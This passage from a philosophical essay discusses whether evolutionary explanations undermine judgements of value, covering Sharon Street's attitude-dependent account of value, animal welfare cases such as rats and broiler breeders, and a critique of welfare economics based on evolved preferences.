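Realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel can accept this. They can agree that a sensation nobody minded would not be bad, and still say that pain is bad regardless of what anyone *judges* about it. A rat in agony presumably has no opinions about value, but its agony is bad for it whatever people think. This is a good reply, and it shows that the disagreement about pain is partly about what to call "realism".

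The evolutionary explanation also seems to matter less for pain than for the bees' sense of duty. If selection had made rest agonising for some animals because their ancestors were in danger whenever they rested, their agony would be as bad for them as ours is for us. As with the broiler breeder's hunger, the origin of the pain makes no difference to how bad it is. People in pain do not usually infer that it is bad from a general conviction, so it is unclear what a debunker would explain away by saying that our confidence about these animals is itself a product of selection.

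### Value that begins with caring

Street thinks that things do matter, and that their value comes from creatures that value things. "Before life began, nothing was valuable", she writes, and then creatures appeared that valued certain things and survived because they did. On her view, selection gave us many of the attitudes on which truths about value depend, so it is no surprise that our attitudes and those truths overlap, whereas realists have to explain how selection led us to truths that were already there.

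This leaves room for mistakes. On one version that Street describes without fully defending, something is a reason for you if you would still judge it to be one after testing all your value judgements against one another and against the facts. Someone who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if that judgement would not survive the test. Sidgwick's remark about the superior bee then raises a real question, because the bee's sacred duty is genuine only if she would still accept it on reflection. Realists will object that a consistently cruel person could pass the test and so have no reason to stop being cruel, a result this version seems unable to avoid.

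Street's paper is mainly about human values, but she allows that animals have simple evaluative attitudes. If she is right, sweetness has value for a rat because the rat cares about it. Selection explains how the rat came to care, but adds no weight to the preference. Its evolutionary origin doesn't discredit it either, unless the preference contains a judgement about value that could be false. If the rat cares only about the taste, saccharin satisfies it as well as sugar does.

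Animals can't reflect on their preferences, however. One substitute is the philosopher Peter Railton's view that a person's good is what that person would want to want if fully informed. It is often hard to say what a fully informed animal would want. A rat infected with *Toxoplasma* would presumably want to avoid cats, but it is much less clear whether a broiler breeder would want her ration.

On the version Street describes, a farmer's reasons also depend on the farmer's attitudes, not the rat's. A farmer who remained indifferent to rats after full reflection would have no reason to feed one, however much sugar mattered to it. Realists can avoid this conclusion by holding that a rat's suffering gives everyone a reason to relieve it, while still agreeing with Street that selection adds no weight to the rat's preference.

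### Welfare economics and evolved preferences

Welfare economics, which assesses how well a society is doing, takes people's preferences as given, regardless of their origin. In 2023 two critics argued from evolutionary biology that it therefore offers no useful insight into well-being.

One way economists judge policies is by adding up surplus, the gains to buyers and sellers. If a car takes $40,000 to make, sells for $60,000 and is worth $70,000 to the buyer, the seller gains $20,000 and the buyer $10,000. Critics object that preferences evolved to promote reproduction, not happiness. People get used to what they buy, so the gain shrinks. If the buyer later decides the car was worth only $55,000, the buyer has lost $5,000 and the total gain is $15,000, half the original figure. People also crave drugs that did not exist when their brains evolved, resent their neighbours' good fortune and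 care too little about the distant future.

The critics conclude that surplus can predict how hard people will resist a policy, such as a ban on alcohol, but not whether the policy is good. They offer no replacement for welfare economics and say that biology can't supply one.

Fading pleasure and addiction are problems for anyone who measures well-being by what people will pay. But the evolutionary explanation adds little to the objection, because a pleasure that fades is worth less whatever makes it fade. The critics also say that addicts would be better off without the drug that gives them the most pleasure. That may well be true, but it requires a view of well-being on which neither a strong preference nor intense pleasure decides how well off someone is, and the critics don't state one.

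They also accuse welfare economics of the naturalistic fallacy. This seems unfair, since economists give weight to preferences because people have them, not because they are natural. Street's starting point is similar, but in the version she describes, reflection can overrule a preference, as it might for an addict who wishes not to want the drug. Economists could allow this too, but they would then need to know what people would want on reflection, which is much harder to observe than what they buy.
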